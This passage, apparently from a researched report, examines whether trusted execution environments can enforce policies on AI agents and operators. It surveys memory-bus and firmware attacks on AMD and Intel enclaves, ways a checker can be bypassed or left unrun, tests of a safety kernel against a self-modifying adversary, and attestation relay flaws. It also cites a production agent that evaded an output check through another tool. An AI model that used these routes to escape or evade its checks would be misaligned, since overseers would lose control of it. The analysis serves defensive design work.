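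The third attack, Mior, also comes from ETH Zurich. *Mior* (2026) describes it as software-only, but the attacker must control a device such as a graphics card, as well as the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware. AI servers contain many such devices, so the device requirement is hardly an obstacle there. The attack read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and a separate test produced a false attestation report. Ciphertext hiding did not stop it. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD lists a fix to the SEV firmware dated August 2026, with firmware for server makers planned for December.

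According to The Hacker News, the Mior team says its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked or its fix. A server with every patch AMD had released by April 2026 was therefore still vulnerable. An auditor who accepts a report from a fully patched machine is relying on the absence of known flaws, and in this part of SEV-SNP, new flaws have soon been found.

StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in January 2026, attacks a different part of the processor. It affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and lets a host administrator disrupt the order in which a protected program runs. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attack can recover a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature and run an attacker's code in the guest's kernel. AMD rated its severity as medium (4.6) and had already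 released microcode patches in July and October 2025. For machines that need high integrity, the researchers also suggested turning off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core.

Nearly all of these attacks are on AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent safeguard but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD publishes some of its firmware source code, which gave them somewhere to start. They cite a review of TDX by Google's Project Zero, which looked for weaknesses that malicious firmware could exploit and found none. The reviewers complained, however, that the lack of specifications and source code made TDX hard to evaluate. More recently, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities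 that Intel and AMD announced in November. Arm CCA's documents indicate that the processor will accept only signed code throughout start-up, which should exclude malicious firmware, but the ETH team had no hardware to test this on.

An AI agent would have to take over the host before it could try any of these attacks, and flaws that would help it do so continue to appear. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, a Czech news report, describes one in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. On a server with an AMD processor, a user with few privileges inside a virtual machine could read and alter the host's memory. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. When the report appeared, Linux distributions had not yet released corrected kernels, so administrators' only defense was to turn off nested virtualization, the feature that contains the flaw.

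Fabricked and Mior would still require such an agent to replace the motherboard's firmware and restart the server. Some motherboards accept only firmware that their maker has signed. A cloud company that designs its own boards can sign any firmware for them, so this safeguard hinders an escaped agent but not the operator.

### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker with physical access can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket to watch or change the traffic on the memory bus. The original SGX had defences against both. It detected altered or outdated memory, and it encrypted the same value to a different ciphertext each time.

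Intel gave up these defences when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older encryption covered at most 512 megabytes of memory and Intel wanted to cover a terabyte. The server version encrypts deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also lacks freshness, the guarantee that memory contains the latest value written to it. TDX and SEV-SNP have the same weaknesses, and the bus attacks of 2025 and 2026 all exploit one or the other.

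In the WireTap attack, published in autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports by monitoring the memory bus of a server with DDR4, the older of the two memory generations now in use. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the setup costs about $1,000. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the attack took about 45 minutes and that Intel replied that it lies outside SGX's threat model and would not get a CVE number.

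Battering RAM, published at about the same time by researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere, describes an attack that cost less than $50 and could alter memory traffic as well as observe it. The attack gave full read and write access to SGX enclaves and falsified attestation under SEV-SNP. It too worked only on DDR4 memory, so it did not show that newer servers were vulnerable.

TEE.fail ended that hope in October 2025 by extending the method to DDR5, the newer generation of memory. The team, which included many of the WireTap researchers, built its setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. An earlier paper had estimated the cost at about $170,000. Intel acknowledges in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

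In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. They took it from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its status for a fully patched machine. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted, on any computer. An operator would need to open only one server to produce false reports for a whole building. Requiring patches would not protect the verifier, because the server would still appear up to date.

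The false reports also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. The researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, much as in the relay attacks on attested connections. This let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI software with no protection. An operator could use the same trick to evade a limit on computation, by showing an inspector a compliant GPU's report while the work ran elsewhere. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone reading the wires.

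DDRop, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, followed in September 2026. It suppresses chosen writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to observe it, which someone might notice, but DDRop works at full speed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists parts worth $159, excluding labour and research costs. The attacker must already control the host's software and needs a few minutes of physical access to fit the board, but can do the rest in software.

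DDRop affects SEV-SNP, TDX and the server version of SGX, and does the most damage to TDX. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another virtual machine's memory and switch it into debug mode. Each attempt at the switch had a 50 per cent chance of success, and the step before it worked every time. TDX's stricter mode, which adds a cryptographic check on memory, protected other people's virtual machines, but the researchers could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves.

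A cloud customer who chooses the stricter mode keeps most of the protection, since the attacker can't tamper with the customer's machine. But the stricter mode doesn't stop an AI operator subject to a policy from running its own software under the name of the approved checker, which doesn't require tampering with anyone else's machine.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, that no simple software patch is possible, and that Intel and AMD both place the attack outside their threat models.

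### The manufacturers' reply

AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's 2020 white paper already contained this exclusion, and the company has applied it fairly consistently. It issued new firmware for an earlier flaw, described in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, that an attacker could exploit either with physical access or, on some systems, through software. When researchers later reported a version that required physical access, AMD declined to provide a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

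This position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears a flaw in the hypervisor, a dishonest administrator working remotely, or another customer on the same server. The cloud company has its own reasons to lock its buildings, and it would lose business if a technician were caught fitting an interposer.

Even here the reply is incomplete, because De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that contractors may have access to the racks, that someone could tamper with memory modules during delivery, and that law enforcement could compel a company to grant access. KU Leuven (2025), announcing Battering RAM, also lists maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as threats. The promise to protect customers from their cloud provider doesn't cover a provider that physically tampers with its servers.

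The reply fails when the policy is meant to restrain the operator. The manufacturers rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but here the operator is the attacker. It owns the building, has as much time as it likes, and doesn't need to hide the work from the guards. The $159 is also trivial next to the price of an AI server.

Some blockchain networks have already tried to use TEEs to protect secrets from the people who own the machines. They let anyone join who can present a valid attestation, wherever the machine is. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from seeing other people's trades first. They also attacked Secret, a network for private contracts with a market value of $57 million. All of Secret's validators, the computers that process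 its transactions, shared one master key, so breaking into a single enclave exposed the whole network.

Several of these networks are now adding checks that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. This works if somebody other than the operator controls the building. For AI, this would require inspectors, seals or a third-party data centre, and the policy would depend on them as well as on the chip.

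Better hardware could narrow the gap, but not soon. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors, so existing servers will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. Chuang and colleagues say that encrypting large memories without these weaknesses needs more research. Gloria Z is more hopeful about the incentives. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already sell or plan services that promise that even the company can't read its users' data, which gives them a commercial reason to want hardware that withstands their own staff. So far, that demand has not led Intel or AMD to bring physical attacks into scope.

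The table matches the attacks to the three adversaries. An operator can attach a device to the memory bus, but an AI process without physical access can't, however skilled it is with software.

| Class of attack | AI process | Host software | Operator with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks between programs in one virtual machine (Turin flaws) | Possible if it shares the machine with the checker | Not needed; the host has stronger attacks | Not needed |
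| Side channels that require the hypervisor (ciphertext attacks, Skyfall) | Only after taking over the host | Yes, until patched or mitigated | Yes; can also delay the patch |
| Attacks on SEV-SNP by host software (RMPocalypse, StackWarp) | Only after taking over the host | Yes, until patched | Yes; can also delay the patch |
| Attacks that also require altered firmware (Fabricked, Mior) | Only after taking over the host and replacing the firmware | Yes, if it controls the firmware, until patched | Yes; can also delay the patch |
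| Watching the memory bus (WireTap, TEE.fail) | No | No | Yes; no patch for current processors |
| Altering traffic on the memory bus (Battering RAM, DDRop) | No, unless a person fits the device and the process takes over the host | Only once a person has fitted the device | Yes; no simple software patch |

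## Why software can run without entering an enclave

An operator can avoid a policy checker in a TEE by not running it, without attacking the TEE. Software runs in a TEE only when other software starts it there, and in most designs that other software belongs to the host.

### Who decides to enter

An SGX processor enters an enclave only when a program issues an instruction to enter it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, the kernel builds the enclave with privileged instructions, and an ordinary application then enters it with an unprivileged instruction, EENTER, or with ERESUME after an interruption. A program that contains neither instruction runs entirely outside any enclave.

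SGX's EENTER instruction can enter an enclave only at predefined addresses. According to *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020), this stops a malicious application from skipping security checks that the enclave's author wants to perform. In the customer-list example, an agent that calls the checker can't skip the address lookup, but it can avoid calling the checker.

An application decides whether to enter an enclave, but the operating system controls whether the enclave can launch and when it runs. The firmware has to enable SGX, and the kernel has to build the enclave. The processor starts the enclave only if its signer's key matches a value in four registers. Linux requires write access to those registers so that the kernel has full control over which enclaves may launch. An interrupt stops a running enclave. The processor then saves the enclave's state in protected memory,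 clears the enclave's data from its registers and returns control to the operating system, which decides when the application runs again.

In SEV, the hypervisor makes these decisions for a whole virtual machine. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on SEV-SNP in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the hypervisor still chooses which virtual machine to run. AMD distinguishes the hypervisor's availability from the guest's. SEV guarantees that the hypervisor can always take back the processor, for example with a timer interrupt, and can end a guest without its cooperation. It does not guarantee the guest any minimum running time, because a malicious hypervisor "can always choose never to run" it.

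Intel excludes denial of service from its security goals for TDX guests on the same grounds. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, sets out the threat model that Linux developers use for both companies' designs, and it excludes denial of service on those grounds too.

Cloud companies need the host to keep control of scheduling because they rent one server to several customers. If a protected machine could prevent the host from taking back the processor, one customer could stop all the others from using the server. The company couldn't look inside that machine to find out what it was doing.

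In TrustZone, the normal world's kernel usually controls entry to the secure world by issuing a secure monitor call, an instruction that switches the processor to that world. An application has to go through the kernel because the processor treats the instruction as an error when a less privileged program issues it, as *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* (2019) describes. An AI agent on a phone could therefore reach a checker in the secure world only if the phone's kernel passed on the request.

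### TrustZone's exception

TrustZone also has two ways to run secure code without a request from the normal world. One is to run it before any normal-world software. The start-up code in ARM Trusted Firmware, an open-source implementation of the secure world's lowest layer, begins at the address where the processor starts after a reset and runs at the highest privilege level. It hands over to normal-world firmware only at the end of the start-up sequence, so the secure world can check the next piece of software and refuse to start it.

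After the handover, software in the normal world gets the firmware's services by making secure monitor calls. Some of these calls are useful in practice, because ARM Trusted Firmware uses them to switch on additional processor cores and manage idle ones. But software can send a file over the network without making such a call.

The other way is to use interrupts. Trusted Firmware-A (formerly ARM Trusted Firmware) can route a secure interrupt to the highest privilege level while the normal world is running. The routing is set in a register at that level, according to the project's *Interrupt Management Framework* documentation. The normal-world kernel can't change that setting.

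*TRACES* (2024), a design for auditing embedded devices as they run, describes a similar arrangement on Arm's microcontrollers. Only secure code can mark an interrupt as secure. When a secure interrupt arrives, the processor pauses the normal program and jumps to the secure handler. A checker with a secure timer could therefore run at regular intervals without relying on the normal-world kernel.

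This provides periodic inspection, which is weaker than a check before each action. Suppose the timer fires every ten milliseconds. A one-megabyte customer list takes less than a millisecond to send over a 10-gigabit network link, so the agent could start and finish the transfer between two inspections. The checker might then find traces of the transfer in the normal world's memory and shut the machine down, but the list would already have been sent. A faster timer shortens the gap between inspections but takes more time away from useful work, and the agent's requests can still reach the network card without going through the checker.

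The inspector also has to interpret what it finds. *Sprobes* (2014) notes that malware in the normal-world kernel can tamper with that world's memory mappings undetected by the secure world. Inspection is more promising for slow activities, such as a weeks-long training run. However, most of that work happens on GPUs, and an inspector on the main processor may be unable to read their memory.

Some research processors offer stronger guarantees. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) cites Aion, which extends a small processor design called Sancus and can guarantee that an enclave runs periodically or responds to an interrupt within a predictable time. The guarantee covers only the device itself, because a message sent over an untrusted network may never arrive.

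### Every route has to pass the checker

A policy that restricts an action, such as sending a file to an outside address, holds only if every route the workload could use to perform that action passes through the checker, and a refusal always blocks the action. A TEE protects the checker but doesn't close routes that bypass it, and a valid attestation of the checker doesn't show whether such routes exist.

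The requirement is easier to test with a diagram that shows every component as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if the first can pass data to the second. If a chain of arrows still leads from the agent to the outside address after the checker is deleted, the agent can evade the policy. The checker therefore has to be what graph theory calls a cut between the two. Whether it is one depends on the whole diagram, and encrypting the checker's memory doesn't remove any arrows. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applies the same requirement to every object in a system.

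The policy's scope also determines where the relevant chains begin: at the agent if the policy restrains only the agent, but at the customer list if it restrains the company, because the company can send the list without involving the agent.

| Route from the list to the outside address | Who can open or close it | What the checker receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks the checker to send the file | The designer of the checker | The file and the address |
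| The agent opens a network connection through the operating system | Whoever configures the host | Nothing |
| The agent gives the file to another program that has network access | Whoever configures the host and that program | Nothing, unless that program also calls the checker |
| The agent saves the file to shared storage and another machine sends it | Whoever runs the storage and the other machine | Nothing |
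| The host software reads the folder and sends the file | The operator | Nothing |
| A second server runs the agent without a checker | The operator | Nothing |

A company restraining its own agent has to find every route the agent could use. The routes in the last two rows are harder for a regulator, because only the operator can close them.

Putting more of the agent inside the TEE helps only partly. Forough and colleagues sketch a system that encloses the agent, its memory, its credentials and the checks on its tools in one attested boundary. External storage, tools and other input and output paths still lie outside that boundary or are only partly covered. Forough and colleagues also cite an evaluation of agents without runtime isolation, in which more than 75 per cent of adversarially crafted shell commands ran successfully. An agent with ordinary access to its machine can often use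 any route available on it.

The table leaves out the case in which the agent sends the list to a permitted partner, who forwards it. The checker receives and approves the agent's request, so the fault is in the policy and closing routes wouldn't help.

### Three failures without tampering

A checker that nobody has tampered with can still fail if the agent never calls it, or if the host refuses to run it or ignores its verdict.

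*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites an example from Galileo, a company that launched a control framework for agents in March 2026. Galileo described a production agent that avoided an output check by taking the same action through a different tool.

The host can ignore a verdict because an SGX enclave cannot enforce it. *On Making Emerging Trusted Execution Environments Accessible to Developers* (2015) explains that the processor prohibits system calls inside an enclave, so execution has to leave the enclave before anything can use the network or the disk. The checker can return "no" to the program outside, but that program can still send the customer list. The log would then contain a correct refusal, and an auditor who read only the log would conclude that the policy had worked.

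Software can still bypass a policy check when a separate machine makes the decision. Dobrin and Chmiel discuss the Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a design published on a Microsoft community blog, in which a separate service decides whether an agent may act. The agent's own runtime, or a related program, still has to request the decision and apply it. Under the design's guidance, builders should not leave a path to the tools that bypasses the service, but the service can't enforce this.

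A verdict becomes binding when the action needs something that only the checker can supply. For example, the company's outgoing gateway could accept only files the checker has signed, provided that files had no other way to leave the company's network.

If the host does not run the checker, the agent's request gets no verdict. The operating system can leave the enclave's thread waiting, or the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine. A checker could send an auditor a signed signal every minute so that a stoppage would show up as a gap. But the host also carries those signals and could delay them, and the auditor would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from a network fault.

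### When the checker doesn't answer

Denial of service is a minor problem for a TEE that stores a secret. *Sanctorum* (2018), a design for a small monitor that manages enclaves, allows the operating system to starve an enclave of resources or destroy it, because neither compromises the enclave's confidentiality or integrity. If a password store never runs, its owner can't use it, but the passwords don't leak.

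A policy checker is useful only if it changes what happens outside the TEE. If the agent's actions go ahead when the checker doesn't respond, the host can bypass the policy by stopping the checker. The checker's keys and rules would remain secret and unaltered, but the agent could still send out a customer list, for example.

The alternative is to fail closed, which means treating silence as a refusal. The checker's own code can't ensure this, because a checker that isn't running can't refuse anything. Failing closed requires:

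- a gate on the only path to the effect, which stays shut unless it receives an approval;
- approvals that are signed, name one specific action and expire, so that nobody can use an old approval while the checker is down;
- the same behaviour during start-up, recovery and maintenance;
- protection for the gate against whoever might stop the checker.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet with a TEE alone. If the gate is a setting in the host's operating system, an operator who can stop the checker can also open the gate.

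When the system fails closed, an attack that stops the checker also stops the agent. An operator who needs the agent therefore has a reason to keep the checker running, but anyone who can overload the checker can halt the company's work. Checkers will also sometimes stop without an attack. The Linux kernel documentation warns that enclaves can lose their memory during power transitions, because the key that encrypts it is temporary. After several such outages, a company may be tempted to let actions through whenever the checker is down, which would again allow the agent to act unchecked.

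### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, propose a design for authorisation that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. Their "kernel" is a program that approves or refuses actions, separate from the kernel of the operating system. They intend it for what they call escapable AI systems, meaning any AI that can reach far enough into its own runtime to affect the controls placed on it. They consider four properties necessary:

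1. **Process separation.** The control runs in a different process from the AI, which cannot write to the control's code, settings or stored data.
2. **A single path.** Every consequential action passes the control before it takes effect, and the deployment provides no other path.
3. **Failing closed.** An action does not go ahead if the control is unreachable, returns an error or gives an answer with an invalid signature. The AI system refuses to start without the control and stops taking consequential actions if the control disappears.
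4. **External evidence.** Every allowed action produces a log entry that outsiders can verify, and the control does not hold the key that signs the chain of entries.

They acknowledge that all four come from older security work. They say the single path is the main difference from Galileo's framework and Microsoft's designs, where the agent or its runtime has to call the control.

The implementation places checkpoints at the web server, in the application's handling of requests, where each tool runs, and in the client software that contacts the safety kernel. Any checkpoint can refuse an action. The build fails if a checkpoint is missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that did not pass through the expected checkpoints. The agent's process won't start if it can't reach the safety kernel.

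Dobrin and Chmiel used two automated tools to prove that the design fails closed. Z3 checked a mathematical model, and Kani checked the actual function that decides whether to let a call through after the safety kernel has been failing. That function takes three small inputs with twelve possible combinations, all of which an ordinary test also covers. The proof is useful, but it concerns only how the function responds to its inputs and cannot show that the agent has no way to bypass the function. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that checks signatures and evaluates policies but did not prove it correct.

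They also tested the safety kernel on a live system, a "world model" from ARYA Labs that proposes and applies changes to its own components. They ran the test in a replica of the production system and built an adversary that tried to rewrite the safety-critical parts. The adversary could forge and replay approvals and create its own signing keys, but the test assumed it could not read the operator's signing key. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, the safety kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused another 300, including 91 harmless ones. A separate campaign of 6,240 adversarial exchanges with the authorisation system also produced no bypass.

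These results support the claim that the safety kernel refuses correctly when it receives a request. They are much weaker evidence about the single path, because every one of the adversary's modification attempts was a genuine request to the safety kernel. The experiment did not measure whether an AI could act without sending one. Dobrin and Chmiel describe the absence of bypasses as evidence about the attacks they tried, not as proof that no bypass exists. They had not commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment, and the test did not confirm that authorised changes persisted.

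Their supplementary Python library also fits poorly with their argument that an AI can reach any control inside its own process, because the library uses a hook in the Python process to report attempts to load new code. The separate checkpoints are more persuasive, provided that the host leaves no way around them.

The design assumes that the adversary is an AI process on a host that the operator keeps secure, and it doesn't need a TEE to defend against that adversary. Ordinary process separation protects the safety kernel, and the operator's network configuration allows only one path. TEEs come up only in a category of tests for forged attestations.

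A TEE would become useful if the agent took over the host. It could keep the agent from rewriting the safety kernel or stealing the key the kernel uses to sign approvals. But the agent would then also control the network configuration, and could open a second path that bypasses the kernel or stop the kernel from running.

The design cannot stop an operator who wants to break the policy. The operator can sign a harmful policy, and Dobrin and Chmiel expect outsiders with the operator's public key to detect this only afterward. They have a prototype that requires several parties to approve such decisions, but the operator could still run the same agent elsewhere without the safety kernel.

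### What TEEs were built to do

Arguably, nobody designed TEEs to compel anything. Costan and Devadas describe SGX's purpose as protecting the integrity and confidentiality of a computation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes using enclaves for AI safety audits, describes their guarantees as privacy and veracity.

The objection is right that TEE products such as SGX haven't malfunctioned when an agent runs without entering an enclave. But that doesn't help a proposal that relies on a TEE to enforce a rule against an unwilling operator. The proposal's designer needs something other than the TEE to make the operator use the enclave.

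That could be hardware with different priorities, as TrustZone's secure interrupts and the Sancus research show. A cloud company would have little reason to buy such servers, though, because its customers could refuse to give them back. It could also be another party that withholds something the operator needs, such as the decryption key for a model.

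## Remote attestation, and keys released only to attested code

A key holder who wants to release a key only to the right code has to know what is running on a machine they cannot inspect. Remote attestation provides evidence of this, but an unwilling operator could exploit gaps in that evidence.

### One attestation, step by step

WhatsApp's Private Processing is a working system with unusually detailed documentation. It runs AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, on chats that Meta's ordinary servers cannot read. The models need more computing power than a phone has, so the app sends the messages to a confidential virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how the phone checks that machine first:

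1. The phone opens a connection with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Its first message contains a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Inside the virtual machine, a program called the attestation agent creates a public key and a matching private key. It bundles the nonce with certificates and records of the software it has loaded.
3. The agent gives AMD's secure processor a hash of the public key and a hash of the bundle. The secure processor adds the launch digest (the virtual machine's measurement), the firmware's patch level and other settings. It signs the resulting report with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the version of its firmware.
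4. The phone checks the signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. The app contains the root key, so nobody on the network can substitute another.
5. The phone confirms that the report matches its own nonce and the public key used for the connection, that the patch level is high enough, and that the measurement is one it accepts.

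WhatsApp closes the connection and sends no messages if it can't verify the attestation, according to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits.

Before the audit, WhatsApp's attestation reports contained no nonce. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could therefore save its report and TLS keys, then run a fake server anywhere in the world that every phone would accept. Requiring each report to contain the phone's latest nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

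The launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before use. The attestation agent, which is in the main file system, then checks each application it loads. If any stage did not check the next, the signed digest would be no evidence about anything loaded after that stage.

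The phone needs a reference value to compare a measurement with. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so a fixed list in the app would soon be out of date. Instead, the app accepts a measurement only if it comes with a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirming that Meta has entered it in a log that researchers can query. The log is meant to stop Meta from running a version that outsiders can't discover, and Cloudflare doesn't judge the code. The log lacks the tree of hashes that some such logs use to expose later changes, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

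Approvals also have to expire, or an operator could keep running an old version with a known flaw. Base images expire after some weeks, and Meta publishes a list of revoked software every three hours. To prevent the host from evading expiry dates by turning back the clock, the virtual machine gets the time from an authenticated network source and counts from there with a processor counter that the hypervisor can't influence.

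A regulator would have to connect the hash of a compiled checker with source code that people can review. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a reproducible build as one solution. Each party compiles the same source code and confirms that it gets the same result. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders couldn't do this with WhatsApp's software images, because the public source code wasn't enough to rebuild them.

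### Settings outside the measurement

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch. They had full access to the source code. They found 28 problems and rated eight of them high severity. Several of the problems would have let an attacker change what the virtual machine did without changing its measurement.

One involved environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. The virtual machine loaded them from a file after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program, to add code that copied every message. The attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts the characters these settings can contain and checks for dangerous variables by name.

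Another vulnerability involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A hypervisor could have supplied tables with fake devices that could access protected memory. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

The app also trusted the firmware's report of its own patch level, and compromised old firmware could report a newer one. The app now checks the reported level against the certificate that AMD signed for that chip. An auditor who wants to refuse machines without the fix for an attack like Fabricked would need the same check.

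In the customer-list example, the checker might read its permitted addresses from a file that the host provides. The operator could then add the forbidden address, and the checker would approve the transfer with its measurement unchanged. The regulator could require the list to be part of the measured image, but every new address would then need a new approval. Or the checker could accept only lists that the regulator has signed and numbered, so that the operator can't write its own list or reuse an old one.

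Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four, two of which were high-severity. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits regards the problems as gaps in the implementation, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other systems to repeat them. Meta had hired the auditors and wanted them to succeed. An operator that dislikes a policy might leave such a gap on purpose, and an auditor without the access Trail of Bits had would find it harder to notice.

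### Reports relayed from another machine

A valid report shows that a TEE somewhere contains the expected code, but not necessarily that the TEE is at the other end of the connection. An attacker between the phone and the server could open a separate connection to a genuine virtual machine, pass on the phone's nonce, and return the resulting report to the phone. The phone would accept the report and send its messages to the attacker.

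To prevent such a relay, the report must contain something tied to the phone's own connection. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines seven combinations of values that designers might put in the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which TLS sets up its keys. A nonce alone doesn't help, because the attacker can forward it. Including the server's public key is better, because the attacker then also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. But if the private key leaks, the attacker can relay the report just as easily.

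The researchers modelled the protocols in ProVerif, which searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found all seven combinations insecure. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, records the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the temporary private key, for example through physical access to the server or a side channel. No patch was available when the entry appeared in March 2026, and a redesign in version 0.7.0 had not removed the flaw.

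WhatsApp's system has a related problem, because the nonce that Meta added after the audit stops an attacker from replaying an old report but not from relaying a new one. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to an internet standards mailing list, points out that the auditors, Trail of Bits, missed the relay attack and had not used formal methods. In its own account, however, Trail of Bits recommends the stronger approach of attesting a value derived from the whole handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, lists Meta's updated specification as still vulnerable.

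Attestation is supposed to establish which machine the client has reached, and a relay defeats this even if every signature is genuine. An operator could keep one compliant server and use it to answer an auditor's questions about a hundred others, much like the borrowed GPU report in the TEE.fail experiments. This is a reason to worry about the flaw despite the fair objection that an attacker with the private key has already broken into the TEE. Sardar and colleagues give a weaker reason, which is that the flaw's severity score, 7.5 out of 10, is higher than Fabricked's. Fabricked's score came from AMD itself, and attacks such as TEE.fail have no score at all.

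The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when both ends share a secret, and including in the report a value derived from that secret. A relay needs two connections, each with its own secret, so the genuine machine's report wouldn't match the client's connection. Sardar is an author of a proposed standard for this method and so has an interest in its success. But others have accepted the criticism. A competing proposal was withdrawn in July 2026, and the vendor Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake in September.

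In *TEE Anchor* (2026), the client also gets proof of which organisation a machine belongs to. If the client trusts that organisation to prevent physical tampering, an attacker elsewhere has little chance to extract the private key. Hess and colleagues similarly advised Meta to document the custody of its processors, since an attestation key stolen from any genuine AMD chip could otherwise be used to sign a false report. Both measures would help a WhatsApp user who trusts Meta's physical security, but they would help a regulator less, because the organisation vouching for the machine would be the one subject to the policy.

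### Changes after launch, and programs that never run

Every report contains the same launch digest for as long as the virtual machine runs, so a report with a new nonce doesn't reveal changes made after launch. Meta limits the damage from a later break-in by restarting its virtual machines regularly and keeping no messages in them after a session. Each of its attestations also includes evidence about software loaded after launch. One channel from the host stays open so that the virtual machine can receive new revocation lists, and software inside the machine must validate every file that arrives. These measures make a break-in less likely and shorter, but a report would still not reveal one.

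A measurement also doesn't show that a program has run. A reviewer can read the start-up script to see whether it starts the checker, provided that the script is part of the measurement and no outside setting can override it. But reviewing the image can't show whether an agent outside the TEE called the checker before a particular action, so evidence of that call has to be attached to the action itself.

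*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies remote attestation to an agent's replies. The TEE first measures the wrapper program and its filter (the guardrail), and the developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper. The hash in each attestation can cover the user's request as well as the reply, which ties the proof to one exchange.

The team, from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. The wrapper ran in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service, so users have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. The team changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. The user's check detected every change.

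Running in the TEE made the replies and the guardrail 25 to 38 per cent slower. On one set of test messages, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small ordinary server that could otherwise run the agent. Most of that difference comes from memory, because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment, including a Linux kernel. The ratio would probably be smaller for an agent that already needed a large server.

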